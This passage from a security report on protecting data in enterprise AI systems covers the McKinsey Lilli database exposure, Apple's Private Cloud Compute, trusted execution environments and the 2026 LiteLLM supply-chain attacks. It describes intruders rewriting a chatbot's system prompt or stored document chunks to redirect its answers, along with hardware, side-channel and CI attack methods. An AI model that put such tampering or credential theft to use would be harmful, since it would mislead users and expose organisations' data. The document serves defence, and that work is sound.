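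Next, someone who knows the data labels each item as, for example, public, internal, confidential or restricted. Most labelling schemes rate data by how much harm would follow if an outsider read it. For AI systems, it helps to rate separately how much harm would follow if an outsider changed it. The manufacturer's system prompt might contain only instructions to be polite and to refuse questions about pay. If it were rated only on secrecy, it would get a low label and weak protection, even though changing it could affect every answer. DHInsights reports that most organisations do not classify their prompts as high-value assets.

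The labels then have to follow the data as software copies and transforms it. Suppose the software splits a confidential 40-page contract into 120 chunks when it enters the document store. If only the original file has a label, nothing in the search index marks those chunks as confidential. Each chunk should therefore carry the contract's label, the list of people who may read it, its deletion date and a reference to the original. Even a chunk that contains only the page number and the company's address gets the same label, which is excessive but safer than relying on software to identify the confidential chunks.

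Embeddings inherit the label too. Researchers have partly reconstructed original text from them, even though they look like meaningless numbers, as Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) notes. Orca concludes that a leaked database of embeddings amounts to a leaked document store. Partial reconstruction doesn't fully support that conclusion, but it is a sensible assumption when choosing a label.

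A training set takes the sensitivity label of its most sensitive item. If one of 10,000 help-desk exchanges mentions an employee's diagnosis, the company either removes that exchange or treats the whole set as restricted. The model's weights take the same label, because a model can repeat parts of its training data. The NSA and its partners recommend masking, which replaces real details with realistic invented ones. If the company masks every name and salary before training, it can keep the style of the answers and give the weights a lower label. They also recommend the same protection for user feedback that later goes into the model.

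Answers and logs are harder to label because they mix sources. If an output takes the same classification as its input, an answer that draws on even one confidential chunk is confidential. If 5% of chunks are confidential and an answer uses ten chosen independently, the chance that at least one is confidential is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Real searches don't choose chunks independently, since a question about holidays rarely turns up contracts, but labels still tend to become stricter. If nearly half of all answers are labelled confidential, employees may start to ignore the label. The manufacturer could reduce the problem by keeping contracts in a separate index that only the sales and legal teams can search.

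Labels protect data only when software enforces rules based on them. Before the model sees any text, the search should exclude every chunk that the employee asking the question may not open. Telling the model in the system prompt to keep contracts secret is a poor substitute, given the success rates of prompt injection. Access rules should also cover engineers who read logs to trace faults. They usually need to know when a request failed and which component caused the failure, but often don't need the text of the conversation.

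The last rule is about deletion. If Lilli's 46.5 million messages had built up evenly over 30 months, deleting each one after 90 days would have left about 4.7 million, a tenth of the total. The reduction would have been smaller if use had grown over time. McKinsey's overview says the firm deletes archived engagement records once its retention requirements expire, but it does not give the periods or mention chat messages by name. There were also about 14,000 more user accounts than McKinsey's roughly 43,000 employees, which may mean the database still contained records of people who had left.

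In a second exposure from the same weeks, the researcher Jeremiah Fowler found three databases from Sears' home repair service that had no password or encryption, according to Wharton. They contained 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings. Some recordings had continued for hours after the call ended, capturing household noise. Sears had no obvious use for this extra audio, and it would not have been exposed if the company had limited what it stored to what it needed.

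Deleting a document means also deleting its chunks, embeddings and backups. Removing data from model weights is harder, because taking an exchange out of the training set does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without it. The NSA and its partners acknowledge that deletion can also conflict with the append-only ledger they recommend. A company can usually satisfy both aims by removing the file's content and recording the deletion in the ledger with the file's hash.

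### Encryption at rest and the Lilli attack

The NSA and its partners recommend encrypting stored data with AES-256, a standard cipher that they also consider resistant to quantum computers. Few attackers try to break the cipher itself, so it matters more where the system decrypts data and for whom.

With disk encryption, the operating system decrypts data as it reads from the disk. A thief who removes the disk from a server can't read it, but every program on the running server receives decrypted files. With database encryption, the database program encrypts its own files and usually its backups, so a stolen backup is usually unreadable too, but the program still decrypts the contents for every command it accepts. With field-level encryption, the application encrypts individual items, such as the text of a chat message, before passing them to the database. The database never has the key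 and can return only scrambled text.

The attacker sent commands through Lilli's application, which had a valid connection to the database, so the database treated them as legitimate requests. Encrypting the disks or the database files would therefore not have stopped the attack. The disks may well have been encrypted even though CodeWall wrote that the messages were "stored in plaintext", because it could only have known that they were readable to someone sending commands.

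Field-level encryption would have helped, because an injected command would have returned 46.5 million unreadable strings, although senders, dates and other unencrypted fields would still have been visible. The database could then no longer search the text of the messages, however. Encryption also fails if the application decrypts data for the wrong person. The separate flaw that exposed employees' search histories might have exposed encrypted histories too, since the application would have decrypted them before returning them.

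Limiting the database account's permissions would have taken less work. The vulnerable endpoint only had to save search queries. If its account had only been able to add rows to the search log, an injected command could not have read the messages or accessed the prompts. McKinsey's overview applies this principle, called least privilege, to its users, but it also applies to programs.

| Measure | Thief with a stolen disk | Injected command that reads messages | Injected command that rewrites a prompt |
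|---|---|---|---|
| Disk encryption | Stops the thief | No effect | No effect |
| Encryption of database files | Stops the thief, also with stolen backups | No effect | No effect |
| Field-level encryption of messages | Protects the messages | Returns scrambled text | No effect |
| Account limited to adding search queries | No effect | Stops it | Stops it |
| Prompts signed outside the database | No effect | No effect | Lets the application detect and reject the change |

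Storing data separately limits the damage in a similar way. If the person close to McKinsey is right, Lilli is an example, because the attacker reached the database's list of files but not the files themselves, which were stored elsewhere. The messages, document passages and prompts had no such separation.

### Protecting the system prompt

When companies change important software, a programmer normally proposes the change, a colleague reviews it, a version control system records who did what, and automated tests run before release. D'Angelo in effect advises treating prompts and search rules the same way, instead of leaving them as ordinary database rows that any program with write access can alter. Wharton's commentary recommends version histories, integrity checks, audit trails and a way to undo unauthorised changes.

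At the manufacturer, an engineer might edit the prompt in the code repository, and the head of the help desk would approve the edit. The release system would then sign the approved text with a private key. The chatbot would check the signature with the matching public key when it starts and each time it loads the prompt. If an intruder had changed even one word of the prompt in the database, the check would fail, and the chatbot would use the last approved version and send an alert.

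Signing the prompt protects it only if the private key is in a system that the chatbot's database account cannot reach. A plain hash stored next to the prompt would not help, because an intruder who can rewrite the prompt can also calculate a new hash and replace the old one. The intruder could still put back an older prompt with a valid signature, perhaps one from before the company told the model to refuse questions about pay. To prevent this, the chatbot has to check a separate source to confirm which version is current.

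These controls slow down prompt changes. A company that adjusts its prompts several times a day, or lets employees write instructions for their own assistants, can't have a manager approve every edit. CodeWall counted 384,000 assistants in Lilli, about seven for each user account. It makes sense to reserve strict review for the few prompts that affect everyone and to give each employee's assistants no more access than that employee has.

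A signature on the prompt also doesn't protect the other text that a model reads. An intruder with write access could edit a document passage so that the chatbot quotes a false bank account from what looks like a genuine contract. The manufacturer could store a signed hash of each chunk when it processes the original document, then check the chunk against that hash before using it. This catches changes in the database but doesn't help if the original PDF already contained a malicious instruction.

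After an intrusion, investigators usually ask what data was taken. Wharton's commentary adds the question of whether anyone altered the model's behaviour. To answer it, investigators need a record of every prompt and when it was active. They can then identify the answers the chatbot gave under a false prompt and warn the people who relied on them.

### Who holds the keys

Large cloud providers encrypt stored data by default, usually with envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the messages, and a second key, kept in a dedicated key service, encrypts the data key. To read a message, the application sends the encrypted data key to the service, which decrypts and returns it if the application has permission. Replacing the second key is practical because the company has to re-encrypt only a few short data keys, not several terabytes of messages. The company can also delete data quickly by destroying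 every copy of the key, which makes the data unreadable wherever it is stored, including in old backups. NSA and its partners list this method, called cryptographic erasure, among the ways to clear a drive before reuse.

With a provider-managed key, the cloud provider creates the second key and decides when to replace it. With a customer-managed key, the customer decides who may use the key, sees a log of its use and can revoke it, for example when leaving the provider or cutting off access during an intrusion. If stolen credentials allow reading a storage folder but not using the key, the thief gets only encrypted files.

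Few organisations use customer-managed keys for AI. Orca Security, which sells cloud security software, examined the production systems of more than 1,200 organisations on its platform in the second quarter of 2026. It found that, for most types of AI service, 87% to 98% of the organisations using the service had not set up such keys.

| Service and what it holds | Organisations without customer-managed keys |
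|---|---|
| Amazon SageMaker notebooks (workspaces for building models) | 98.4% |
| Google Vertex AI models | 94.8% |
| Azure OpenAI accounts | 91.6% |
| Amazon Bedrock custom models | 89.5% |
| Amazon Bedrock training data | 89.5% |
| Google Vertex AI training pipelines | 87.5% |
| Amazon SageMaker endpoint configurations (settings for models in live use) | 8.3% |

Orca's summary describes encryption as "effectively absent across all clouds". That is wrong, because provider-managed keys also encrypt data at rest, as Orca's own chapter on encryption explains. The scans show who controls the keys. Woo (2026) calls the result an "encryption gap" in *2026 State of AI Security*, an article that first appeared on Orca's site. Woo also applies the percentages to AI workloads, although Orca's stated method is to count organisations. An organisation might protect most of its workloads and still be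 counted because of one.

The last row of the table also falls far outside the headline range. Over 90% of organisations had set up their own keys for SageMaker models in live use, so they evidently knew how, but they had not done so for the workspaces where they build models. Orca argues that these priorities are backwards, since those workspaces often contain raw training data. The argument is reasonable, but the 98.4% figure for notebooks is hard to reconcile with the 78.3% given elsewhere in the report for SageMaker organisations with no encryption through Amazon's key service.

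Orca's figures are also not comparable with the 22% of respondents in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey who said they classify and encrypt AI data, because a company that uses its provider's keys can do both. Using the provider's keys is a defensible choice for many companies, since customer-managed keys take work and a company that deletes one by mistake may lose its data permanently. The manufacturer might use its own key for the customer contracts and help-desk exchanges and the provider's key for the machine manuals.

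A customer-managed key would not have stopped the attack on Lilli either. The application would have needed permission to use the key to show consultants their own conversations, and the attacker's commands came through the application. McKinsey could have revoked the key once it knew about the intrusion, but that would have shut Lilli down for everyone. Who holds the key also makes no difference while the model is processing the data, because protecting it then requires encryption in use.

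## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and encryption while a model runs

When an employee asks the manufacturer's chatbot about sick pay, the question travels over an encrypted connection, and the company can encrypt the log that stores it. But while the model runs, it processes the question as readable text, which anyone who fully controls the server can normally read. Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, and Apple designed it so that even Apple can't read them.

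### Where ordinary encryption stops

Websites and apps usually encrypt data in transit with TLS, the protocol behind secure web addresses, which protects a message as it travels between two computers. In a data centre, the second computer is often a load balancer, which decrypts incoming requests and distributes them among the servers. Messaging apps avoid this intermediate decryption with end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient have the keys. But if the recipient is a model in the cloud, the server has to decrypt the message before the model can answer it.

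Apple's June 2024 technical overview, *Private Cloud Compute*, gives three reasons why users of a conventional AI service have to trust the provider. Outsiders can't check a promise not to log requests, and a load balancer might record thousands of them while engineers trace a fault. Users can't confirm which software a server is running. Administrators need powerful access during outages, and criminals steal their passwords to get it.

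Fully homomorphic encryption would let a server process a request without decrypting it. The server calculates with encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result that only the user can read. If a user encrypts 3 and 4, for example, the server can add them without learning either number, and the user decrypts the answer as 7. But each step often takes thousands of times longer than it would on readable numbers, and a large language model performs billions of steps for every word. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's review of Apple's design, concluded that the technique did not yet scale to such models. Apple therefore lets its servers decrypt requests and tries to control everything that happens to the readable text.

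### One request from start to finish

Apple set five requirements for PCC:

| Requirement | Meaning | Examples of how PCC enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | A server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it | Deletion after the reply, new disk keys at every restart |
| Enforceable guarantees | Privacy depends on technical limits instead of promises | Load balancers have no keys to decrypt requests |
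| No privileged runtime access | Engineers can't reach user data, even during an outage | No remote login, no general-purpose log |
| Non-targetability | An attacker can't single out one user without attacking the whole system | A relay hides the user's network address |
| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can check that the live servers run the software they inspected | Devices refuse servers whose software isn't in a public log |

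Suppose someone asks an iPhone to summarise a long email exchange with a hospital, and the task is too large for the phone. The phone contacts PCC through a relay run by another company, so Apple doesn't see the phone's network address. The phone presents a single-use credential that shows it may use the service without identifying its owner. Apple's load balancer receives only this credential and the few details needed to choose a model, and it replies with a short list of servers that are probably free.

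The phone then checks that each of those servers has a certificate, which Apple issues only after inspecting the hardware. Apple takes high-resolution images of the components during manufacturing, seals the server with a tamper switch and checks it again at the data centre, where an outside observer monitors the process. The server must also supply a signed measurement, which is a hash of the code it is running. If the measurement doesn't match a release in Apple's public log, the phone won't send the server any data.

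The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers that pass can read it. This limits the damage from a single compromised server. If each phone encrypted its request for 5 servers chosen at random from 1,000, an attacker who controlled one server could decrypt about 0.5% of requests and couldn't choose whose.

The server decrypts the request with a key in its Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that does not let anyone copy the key. The server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for it, and nobody can load more while it is running. After returning the model's summary, the server deletes the request. It also periodically recycles the memory areas it used, in case a fragment remains. The Secure Enclave creates new random keys for the disk at each restart and does not keep the old ones, so anything a program wrote to the disk by mistake becomes unreadable.

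Apple contrasts this with services in which every application server has a password for the whole database, so an intruder in one server can read the data of users who aren't logged in. McKinsey's Lilli was vulnerable in much the same way. An intruder in a PCC server might see requests in progress, but would find no archive of 46.5 million messages to copy. That protection depends on PCC not needing to retain data. The manufacturer's chatbot needs a document store and probably some logs, and a similar design would protect that data only while the model was using it.

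### Inspection by outsiders

Apple promises to publish the software of every PCC release it puts into service. The deadline is 90 days after Apple adds the release to the log, or sooner if related software updates come out. Phones may therefore use a release before researchers can examine it, but Apple can't later remove the release from the log without detection.

Researchers can use a Mac to run the software in a simulated PCC server. They can read the source code of some important parts, including the program a device uses to check servers and the filter that limits what a server can log, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. Most of the rest is available only as compiled programs, which take much longer to understand. Apple pays between $50,000 and $1 million for flaws that break PCC's privacy or security, SecurityWeek reports.

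One of these rewards, of $150,000, went to a researcher named Drinor at the security company Sentry. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a path traversal flaw in the program that prepares a PCC server when it starts. This kind of flaw lets an attacker write files outside the intended folder. Drinor could use it to write files with full system privileges and redirect operating data, including data about the model's work, to an outside server. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), uses Apple's narrower description, in which an attacker "in a privileged network position" might be able to leak sensitive information. If Apple's description is right, an outside attacker would first have needed to gain a foothold in the network. The record lists releases before 5E290.3 as affected.

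Drinor found the flaw with Apple's own research tools, which is good evidence that opening the system to outsiders improves it. The phone's check would have accepted a server running the flawed software, because the software was a genuine Apple release. Apple has commissioned an outside audit of PCC, but a phone uses its own checks of the server to decide whether to send a request.

### Trusted execution environments and remote attestation

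Few organisations can design their own processors and operating system as Apple did, so most would use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a commercial processor that hides code and data from the machine's owner. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE separates three roles: a cloud company runs the chip, a manufacturer such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data.

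Current server processors can protect an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares hardware with others. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the cloud company's software can't read. Intel's version of this technology is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. A customer can use a protected virtual machine to train a model as well as to run it.

Suppose the manufacturer wants to use a rented data centre to fine-tune its chatbot on the help-desk exchanges. It encrypts the exchanges, uploads them and keeps the key. When the protected virtual machine starts, the processor calculates a hash of the software that the machine loads. In a process called remote attestation, the manufacturer sends the machine a random number, and the processor returns a signed report containing the hash, the random number and a public key belonging to the virtual machine.

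The manufacturer checks that the signature traces back to Intel or AMD, that the hash matches the training program it approved, and that the random number is the one it just sent. If all three checks pass, it encrypts the data key with the public key and sends it. The virtual machine can then decrypt the exchanges and train on them, while the cloud company's administrators see only encrypted memory.

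Most of the calculation happens on graphics processors (GPUs), which need their own protection. NVIDIA's confidential computing encrypts data moving between the main processor and the GPU, and the GPU produces its own attestation report. Because this works only with a virtual machine protected by technology such as TDX or SEV-SNP, the customer has to check the attestation reports from both the virtual machine and the GPU.

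The encryption adds delay mainly when data moves. Once a chatbot has loaded its model, it sends little data to the GPU with each question, and the slowdown for a large language model on NVIDIA's H100, a widely used older GPU, is typically below 10%. Training moves far more data, especially when spread across several GPUs. Some setups save time by leaving part of that traffic unencrypted. *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, quotes release notes that describe one multi-GPU mode as leaving the links between GPUs unencrypted. A reply confirms that an attacker with physical access could read data on those links, although the equipment may be hard to obtain because the links use NVIDIA's proprietary technology.

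### WhatsApp's version, and Apple's move to Google Cloud

Meta built WhatsApp's Private Processing from AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. The system can summarise messages for users who opt in, and Meta is not supposed to be able to read those messages. Trail of Bits audited it before launch and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that several of the issues broke the privacy guarantee even though the attestation report would still have looked valid.

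In one case, the system loaded a settings file after the processor had calculated the hash. A malicious insider at Meta could have used the file to run other code, which might have copied every message, and WhatsApp users' phones would not have detected the change. In another, the hash did not cover the tables that describe the hardware to the operating system, so the cloud software could have presented a fake device with permission to read the protected memory.

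The phones also accepted the processor firmware's own statement about which security patches it had, so outdated firmware could list patches it didn't have. Because the reports contained no random number or timestamp, an attacker who broke into one server once could have kept its report and keys, set up a fake server anywhere and presented the old report to users indefinitely. The random number in the manufacturer's exchange is meant to prevent this.

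Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues and partly fixed four. It left eight minor ones and gave its reasons for each. Trail of Bits considers the basic design sound and blames the faults on the implementation. It argues that many of them would have shown up in negative testing, in which testers feed a system hostile input or make a component misbehave. Trail of Bits sells this kind of review, but Meta's repairs suggest that the main faults were real.

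Apple had an easier task in one respect, because it designed the processor, server and operating system together and could include all the code in its measurement. Meta had to connect parts from several suppliers, and some of the worst faults were in the connections between those parts. A single supplier can still make serious mistakes, as the flaw Drinor found shows.

Apple now faces some of the same difficulties as Meta. In June 2026, it announced that some new features would run in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors with TDX. NVIDIA says the GPUs are from its Blackwell generation. InfoQ (2026) reports that the Apple-designed servers remain in use alongside them. *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026) describes a notice that Apple introduced in July for these features.

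Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* keeps the five requirements and adds safeguards for the new hardware. Apple maintains an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the PCC fleet. For components that could leak user data, attestation must rely on at least two sources of trust from independent suppliers. The keys are kept in a separate protected virtual machine that receives no outside input. Google's contributions include its Titan security chip and open-source host software that outsiders can inspect (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*).

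Apple's devices still accept only software that Apple has approved, but the full set of protections was not in place at the start. Apple planned to phase it in during a summer preview, and to publish an updated security guide and details of the research programme later in the year.

Companies without Apple's budget can rent similar hardware. Google announced a preview of protected virtual machines with NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, which InfoQ describes as an alternative to more expensive machines with H100s. The manufacturer would also have to decide which hashes to accept and test what happens when a check fails, which would be harder than renting the hardware.

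### Physical attacks on memory

TEEs are weaker against someone who can open the server. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that places a small device between a memory module and its slot to observe the encrypted data. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that hobbyists can build the equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. Two attacks published shortly before, Wiretap and Battering RAM, worked in a similar way but only on older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on DDR5, which current servers use.

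All three attacks exploit deterministic memory encryption. If a program writes the same data to the same place twice, the encrypted result is the same both times. An observer can't decrypt the data directly but can recognise repetitions and work out what some of them stand for. Intel's early TEEs protected only a few hundred megabytes and used stronger encryption that avoided such repetition. Servers have to protect up to terabytes of memory, and the stronger method would slow them down considerably.

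The researchers used the attack on machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, and extracted the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can sign a report for a computer that has no protection. In the fine-tuning example, the signature, hash and random number would all look correct, and the manufacturer would send its data key to the attacker. The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from someone else's GPU, because the report was not tied to a particular virtual machine. On AMD's newest processors, they extracted secret keys from a protected virtual machine.

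The manufacturers do not dispute the results. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its protection does not cover such physical attacks, and AMD announces in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no countermeasures for the same reason. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that an update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory. An Intel spokesman told the journalist Dan Goodin that fuller protection would add significantly to costs. NVIDIA replied that physical security, together with protections such as TDX, reduces the risk to its GPUs.

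Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, criticises the manufacturers for not making this exclusion prominent and identifies more than a dozen organisations that described the protection in confusing or false terms. HD Moore, who founded the security company runZero, was surprised that physical access was out of scope "when it's the entire point". He is right about customers who use a TEE because they don't trust the server's owner, but the exclusion matters much less to customers who trust the data centre's guards and mainly fear intruders over the network.

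The danger is therefore greatest where strangers operate the servers, as in some blockchain networks that anyone can join. The large cloud companies restrict access to their machines, which makes the attack much harder, although a dishonest insider or a government order could get around those restrictions. Meta told Goodin that WhatsApp's additional protections would prevent an attacker from impersonating its servers, but did not dispute that TEE.fail could extract secrets from the AMD hardware.

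The researchers did not attack PCC. Their results cover Intel and AMD processors and, through forged or borrowed reports, NVIDIA GPUs, so they don't apply directly to Apple's own servers. Apple also assumes that some attackers will have physical access, and relies on inspecting hardware and spreading requests across servers to limit what those attackers can gain. PCC on Google Cloud, however, uses TDX. There, the ledger and the second source of trust should prevent an attacker from joining the fleet with only a key stolen from a machine elsewhere, but they would not stop someone with access to a genuine PCC machine from observing its memory.

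Other services are starting to adopt a similar remedy. A customer can accept only processors on an approved list, or require proof that a machine is in a known data centre. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, calls for a separate signed statement about who has custody of the hardware and whether it is protected from tampering. An ordinary attestation report covers neither. The manufacturer could ask its cloud provider for such a statement before sending the key.

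### Encrypted traffic and long-lived data

An attacker can sometimes learn what a user is asking about without access to the server. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model generates it. TLS encrypts the words, but an observer on the network can still see the size and timing of each packet. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained programs to recognise the topic of a user's question from these patterns. An internet provider or someone on the same office network could try the same attack.

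McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, tested 28 popular models. Their programs often scored above 98% on a measure that combines how many target conversations an attack finds with how rarely it is wrong. They also simulated a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on a sensitive topic such as money laundering. For many models, the attack found 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. In a million conversations, about 100 would be on the topic, and the observer would identify between 5 and 20 of them.

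With this attack, an observer can recognise only topics they have prepared for and cannot read the actual words. That can still do harm, because a nosy manager at the manufacturer might learn that someone had asked about redundancy or a serious illness.

A TEE doesn't prevent this leak, because it occurs on the network. McDonald and Bar Or tested three remedies: adding random padding to the packets, sending several pieces of the answer together, and inserting extra packets. Each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral have since added text of random length to their streamed answers. The manufacturer could also turn streaming off, which would hide the pattern of individual pieces but make employees wait for the whole answer. An eavesdropper could still see the total length and the delay.

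An attacker can also record encrypted traffic now and read it later if the cryptography fails. A powerful enough quantum computer could break much of today's public-key cryptography, and NIST designed its post-quantum standards to resist such machines. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) gives a second reason to switch to those standards. It reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards. Training data that has to stay secret for decades, such as medical records, should therefore be among the first to move to those standards, because switching later can't protect copies an attacker has already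 recorded.

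## The two LiteLLM compromises of 2026

A customer can use remote attestation to check which program a server is running, but not whether an intruder tampered with that program before its release. In 2026, intruders twice tampered with releases of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that sends requests to many providers' AI models. In March, they stole the project's publishing passwords and uploaded two malicious versions. LiteLLM rebuilt its release pipeline, but in October an attacker took over the new pipeline and used it to build, sign and publish a third malicious version.

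### A gateway full of keys

LiteLLM is a gateway that saves companies from writing separate code for each model provider they use. Programmers write every request in one format, and LiteLLM converts it, passes it to the provider and tracks the cost. To do this, it needs the company's key for every provider. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that this puts the most valuable keys of a company's AI systems in one place.

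LiteLLM had more than 95 million downloads a month in March, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, an article on Mozilla.ai's blog. Some people install it without knowing. If the manufacturer's programmers install an AI agent toolkit that depends on LiteLLM, the installer also fetches LiteLLM from PyPI, the public library of Python packages. It usually takes the newest version unless someone has specified one.

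### The March attack

The attack began with Trivy, a free scanner that searches software for known vulnerabilities. Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* describes how intruders extracted a privileged access token from the Trivy project. The Trivy team disclosed the intrusion on 1 March and replaced its credentials but missed some, so the intruders kept their access.

On 19 March, a group known as TeamPCP used that access to publish a malicious Trivy version, 0.69.4. It also changed the version tags of a companion tool that runs Trivy in automated builds. A tag is a label that points to one state of the code, and anyone with enough access can redirect it. Pluto Security counts 76 of 77 tags redirected, and BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* counts 75 of 76. The malicious code collected passwords and keys before the real scan started, so builds appeared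 to finish normally.

JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that LiteLLM's pipeline script installed the newest version of the Trivy scanner on every run and never compared the file with a known checksum. The pipeline therefore installed the malicious version, which could read LiteLLM's publishing credentials. At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, and 1.82.8 followed soon after.

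The attackers uploaded the packages directly to PyPI without changing the main branch of LiteLLM's source code, so even a programmer who carefully read the code on GitHub that morning would have found nothing wrong. The uploaded packages contained a program that copied cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials from the machines where they were installed and sent them to the attackers.

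A mistake in the malware led to its discovery. In version 1.82.8, the malware ran whenever Python started, and because it started Python itself, it kept launching new copies. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, a developer's computer ran out of memory, and he traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings. The attackers then flooded the GitHub discussion with spam and used a stolen maintainer account to close it as "not planned", according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. For a while, the attackers partly controlled the project's official channel for warning users.

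LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the two packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. Integrity360's timeline shows that PyPI didn't block the project until 13:38 UTC, which would mean the packages were available for almost three hours. LiteLLM addresses its advice to anyone who installed the software between 10:39 and 16:00, and this longer window is safer to check. LiteLLM's scripts for searching old builds stop at 12:44 by default, so a company that ran them unchanged could have missed an affected build.

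### The damage, and Mercor

In August, the security company CloudSEK published an estimate of the victims. paddo (2026), in *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies*, reports more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 build pipelines, and says CloudSEK compiled the list from stolen data the attackers had left in public. ISA Cybersecurity's *Five Lessons Learned from the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* gives nearly 2,500 corporate domains rather than more than 2,500 organisations.

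The estimate averages roughly 174 pipelines per organisation. A few very large companies may account for most of the pipelines, or the count may include repeated runs of the same pipeline. Some of the organisations may also have lost data through Trivy rather than LiteLLM, because Snyk found the same malicious code and collection servers in both attacks. If a company appears in the stolen data, the attackers obtained something belonging to it, but they did not necessarily use it to break in.

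The best-known victim is Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data made by human specialists. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM compromise. Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have taken several terabytes of Mercor's data. Mercor's confirmation did not cover the group's claims about what it stole, so the only source for that amount is Lapsus$ itself.

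The case matters even to companies that never installed LiteLLM. A supplier of training data knows what its customers are teaching their models and holds personal details of the people who prepare the data. If the manufacturer had sent its help-desk exchanges to such a supplier for checking, an intruder could have stolen them from the supplier, even if the manufacturer protected its own copy well.

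### Three causes, and an image that escaped

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, named three causes three days after the attack. Both are executives of the company behind LiteLLM.

All the steps of the pipeline shared one environment. The scanner only had to read code and report vulnerabilities, but it could access everything that the step publishing new versions could.

LiteLLM also stored long-lived publishing passwords for PyPI and two Docker registries in its pipeline's settings. A thief could copy them during one scan and use them days later from another computer.

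LiteLLM's pipeline also did not pin the Trivy scanner, meaning it did not fix exactly which version a build could use. It therefore accepted any new Trivy release without anyone deciding that it should.

Removing any one of these weaknesses would probably have stopped the attack. With a pinned scanner, the malicious version would not have run. In an isolated environment, it would have run but found no publishing passwords. Credentials that lasted only minutes would have expired before the attackers tried to upload anything, unless the attackers had acted during the build.

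The compromise did not affect users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs to run. LiteLLM built the image from a list of fixed versions, so it did not include the two malicious packages from PyPI. The company's own security scan did not use fixed versions.

### Delve, and what a sound audit would have found

LiteLLM was displaying SOC 2 and ISO 27001 credentials when the attack happened. It had obtained them through Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for audits. Delve was accused of fabricating compliance evidence for its customers. It denied this, saying that independent auditors, not Delve, reach the conclusions and issue the reports. The accusation is about Delve's general practice and does not establish that any record about LiteLLM was false.

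For at least one of the three causes, it is doubtful that an honest audit would have kept the attackers out, so we cannot conclude that the fake audit let them in.

The long-lived passwords were the weakness an honest auditor would have been most likely to catch. Auditors commonly ask where a company keeps its credentials, who can read them and how often it replaces them. But LiteLLM could have replaced its passwords every 90 days, passed the check, and still had the current ones stolen through the scanner.

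An audit might or might not have caught the shared environment, depending on the auditor. ISO/IEC 27001 includes a control for separating development from live systems, and an auditor who knew build pipelines well might have applied it to the steps within a pipeline. Another might have found that the servers customers use were properly separated from the programmers' test machines and looked no further.

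Auditors would most likely have accepted the unpinned scanner, because neither scheme requires a company to fix the version of each tool in its pipeline. The scans would even have counted in LiteLLM's favour, since auditors look for regular vulnerability scanning and would have seen a year of genuine, completed scans.

A penetration test limited to LiteLLM's gateway would have missed all three. The tester needed to act as a malicious tool inside the pipeline and try to publish a release. The manufacturer could run this test in an afternoon by replacing its scanner with a harmless program that lists every password it can read.

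On 30 March, LiteLLM announced that it was going through both certifications again, with another compliance company, Vanta, and independent auditors.

### What each repair stops

LiteLLM paused its releases for a week while Google's Mandiant team and the security company Veria Labs examined its systems. Version 1.83.0 was the first release from a pipeline that LiteLLM had rebuilt from scratch, according to LiteLLM's *v1.83.0*.

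The first measure was a plan to isolate unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in four separate environments. In *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, Dholakia adds that checking the code and releasing it now happen in different repositories. A malicious scanner can still falsify its own results or copy the source code, but it can't read passwords that aren't in its environment.

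LiteLLM replaced its stored PyPI password with short-lived credentials, using a system called Trusted Publishing. LiteLLM tells PyPI in advance which automated process, in which repository, may publish its packages. When that process runs, GitHub confirms its identity, and PyPI gives it a token that expires within minutes. This would have blocked the March attackers, who uploaded from their own computer with a copied password.

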